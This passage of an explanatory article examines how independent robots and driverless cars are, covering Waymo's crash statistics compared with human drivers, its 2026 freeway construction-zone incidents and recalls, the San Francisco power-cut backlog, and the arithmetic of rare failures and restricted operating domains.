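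The people nearby also made long runs easier. Engineers answered the robots' emails, and staff or visitors pushed them away from obstacles. But a private home may have nobody around for most of the day. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that teams record every missed docking and how long it took to recover from each failure.

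Sobi needed help about once every 5 km. A robot vacuum that cleans 50 square metres in strips 20 centimetres wide drives about 250 metres per clean. At Sobi's rate, it would need help about once every 20 cleans, or every three weeks if it cleaned daily.

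## Driverless cars and the limits set on where they work

Driverless taxis have the most complete public records of any large robot fleet. Companies that run them in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The largest company, Waymo, also publishes its driverless mileage. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel, more than 400,000 times as far as the CoBots drove in three years.

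### Level 4 and Level 5

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation in its J3016 standard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, explains the upper levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, a person must stay alert the whole time. At Level 3, the person can stop watching in specified conditions but must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, but none exists yet.

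The "certain conditions" at Level 4 are the car's operational design domain, the stated places and conditions in which it is meant to work. For example, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), a permit that California gave Waymo in 2018 allowed test cars to drive day and night within a marked area, on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph. The cars could also handle fog, but snowstorms and towns outside the marked area were beyond the domain.

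J3016 therefore distinguishes narrow from broader autonomy. Even a Level 5 car would be general only in that it could drive almost anywhere, since it could do nothing except drive. The standard also does not require it to drive in conditions that no human driver could manage, such as a white-out.

A car's level of automation doesn't indicate how wide its domain is. A shuttle that runs along one private road and a taxi that covers most of Los Angeles can both be Level 4. NIST's working group had the same problem with its levels of autonomy.

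A Level 4 car also has to bring itself to a safe stop if it can't continue, since nobody on board is responsible for taking over. To do that, its software must detect that conditions have changed. This is easy at the edge of a permitted area, which is marked on a map, but harder when a road crew has recently closed a lane.

### Maps and remote staff

Like many robot vacuums, Waymo's cars compare their sensor readings with a stored map. Before the company opens a new area, its staff drive the streets and record lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights in three dimensions. If a car later detects a difference, it uploads the data, and the thousands of other cars in the fleet receive the correction, sometimes after staff have checked it. However, the first car to reach a new closure has only its own sensors to rely on.

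Waymo says that in difficult or unusual situations, its cars can also contact a remote worker for more information about their surroundings. The software still does the driving. The company cites an outside audit which found that this arrangement follows industry best practice and that the cars count as autonomous. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. He disagrees and calls the cars "highly automated", with many people working behind the scenes.

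Help for a driverless car counts as an intervention if the car has stopped and needs an answer before it can move again, but not if the car would have managed without it. Waymo's safety page reports crashes per mile, not requests for help per mile, so its figures don't measure how independent the cars are.

### The crash record on surface streets

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are per million miles and include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

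| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over 271.3 million miles, this means about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo calculates their crash rates from police reports and official mileage estimates, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56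 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo did this analysis itself. It publishes the data, and its researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, have described the method in peer-reviewed papers, but outsiders had good reason to repeat the comparison in another way. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did so for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas, who had 901,525 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles.

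Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone spans reductions of roughly 60% to 76%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as in Waymo's analysis. The study still relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and on crash reports written by the companies.

The two analyses differ more on individual cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, 76% fewer in Phoenix, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The two studies count different kinds of crash, and the choice of comparison area probably matters too. IIHS compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers across a wider region that includes Oakland, while Waymo adjusted for the dense streets its cars use most.

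About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, since empty seats can't explain the drop in airbag deployments.

Neither analysis covers freeways. Waymo considers its freeway mileage too small for a comparison, and its driverless cars didn't use freeways during the period that IIHS studied. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The 82% figure is therefore strong evidence about city streets, but it doesn't apply to freeways, where Waymo had its most serious trouble in 2026.

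### Closed lanes and dark traffic lights

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026, some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company paused freeway rides across the country and in June recalled nearly 4,000 cars to correct their software. It gradually resumed the rides from late July.

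On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson calls the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. On November 5, three cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

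Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company still carries passengers on surface streets and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, which cars had entered 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays a report that the cars already have an update for this fault. In late November, the closed-lane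 fault still had no final remedy. Waymo says that none of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury.

The failures after the summer's corrections are more worrying than the first ones because Waymo knew about the problem in May and had recordings of it, yet its cars entered closures again within about four months of returning to freeways. The corrections may have covered only the ways in which cars had entered closures in the spring. Robots trained with domain randomisation have a similar weakness. But people also drive into roadworks, and the DMV's statement gives no human rate, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars do this more often.

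An earlier failure affected many cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop and had passed through more than 7,000 of them that day. However, the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, and there were so many requests at once that the answers came late.

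A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, one worker can answer 120 an hour and a team of five can answer 600. During a power cut, each car might reach 20 dark lights an hour and ask for help at one in ten. That makes 1,600 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 1,000 every hour. The service would fail even if the policy for dark lights were correct, because the company had staffed the team on the assumption that cars would need help at different times.

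### How a safe average can hide a rare failure

Even on the roads that the safety figures cover, an average says little about rare conditions. Suppose cars meet some unusual condition once in 100,000 miles, or ten times per million miles. If each encounter has a probability p of causing an injury crash, and the rate in all other conditions is r per million miles, the overall rate is

R = r + 10p

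Waymo's actual injury-crash rate, r, is 0.67. Suppose the cars handle the unusual condition so badly that 1% of encounters injure someone. The overall rate then rises by 0.10 to 0.77, which is 80% below the human rate of 3.77 instead of 82% below. If people had an injury crash in only one of every 10,000 such encounters, then in that condition the cars would be 100 times as dangerous as people, but they would still be far safer overall.

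Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year, about the American average, would meet the condition roughly once in seven years. Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, so its cars drove about 51 million more by the end of June, or roughly 560,000 a day. At that rate, the fleet would meet the condition five or six times a day and injure someone in it about 20 times a year.

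A failure that hurts nobody doesn't change the injury rate. If the cars drove into a closed lane in a work zone at every one of those encounters, several times a day, the figure would still be 82% as long as the workers always got out of the way.

Waymo says its cars have driven the equivalent of hundreds of human lifetimes and regularly meet challenging situations, such as another car running a red light. It argues that their crash rate wouldn't be so low if they couldn't handle many of these situations. This argument holds for situations common enough to affect the crash rate but, by the calculation above, not for a condition that occurs once in 100,000 miles.

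More driving would provide the evidence, but slowly. If n encounters pass without an injury crash, the highest risk per encounter still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05. To show that the risk is below one in 10,000, the cars would need about 30,000 encounters without an injury crash. At one encounter per 100,000 miles, that would take three billion miles, or nearly 15 years at the fleet's pace in spring 2026.

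Staged tests are much faster. If 50 cars each approached 20 mock closures a day, they would reach 30,000 encounters in a month. But the company would have to know which condition to stage, and real road crews might set out cones in ways the testers hadn't tried.

The software also changes over those years. Reimer points out that the cars may now behave differently from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo responds that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total, and about a fifth of its miles did come from the latest three months. The average is therefore fairly current, but the latest version can be judged on even fewer encounters with any rare condition.

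### Restricting the environment

A company can keep a robot out of the conditions it handles badly instead of improving the robot, and this works immediately. The November pause stopped driverless cars from carrying passengers into freeway closures, which the corrections made since May had failed to do. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on the streets where its record is good.

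A restricted service can also prevent injuries years before a Level 5 car exists. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Reimer, however, thinks that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, partly because the public expects machines to do better. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head objects to expecting driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

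Road authorities can also change the environment to suit the cars. Under California's 2026 rules, emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter, as Sierra Daily News reports. Officials can send the order electronically and direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Road crews could similarly alert the cars by registering every closure in a shared database or putting transmitters on their cones. A transmitter would move with its cone, as the infrared beams on a Roomba's dock move with the dock.

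The weakness of this approach is that someone has to keep the database up to date every day. If a region had 200 closures a night and crews correctly registered 99% of them, two would be missing. The cars would have to recognise those two from cones and signs, an ability the database was meant to make less important. The approach also shifts work from the company that profits from the cars to road crews and the police.

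Restrictions can also make travel less safe. Passengers who would have taken a driverless car on the freeway may drive themselves instead. If the cars are safer than people there, as they are on city streets, a freeway ban causes some injuries while preventing others. Nobody can yet calculate the net effect, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a reliable crash rate. Supervised tests can still collect driving data during a ban, but more slowly than a full service would. This matters most to developers who expect more data to solve the problem.

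Unusual events can also happen inside the area where a car is allowed to drive. The power cut happened in the middle of San Francisco, where Waymo had permission to drive and years of experience. Restrictions work well for conditions that someone can identify beforehand, such as snow or freeways. In other conditions, a car must at least be able to recognise that something is wrong and respond safely without waiting for a person. Stopping is often the simplest response, but during the power cut the stopped cars blocked junctions, and on a freeway a stopped car could cause a crash.
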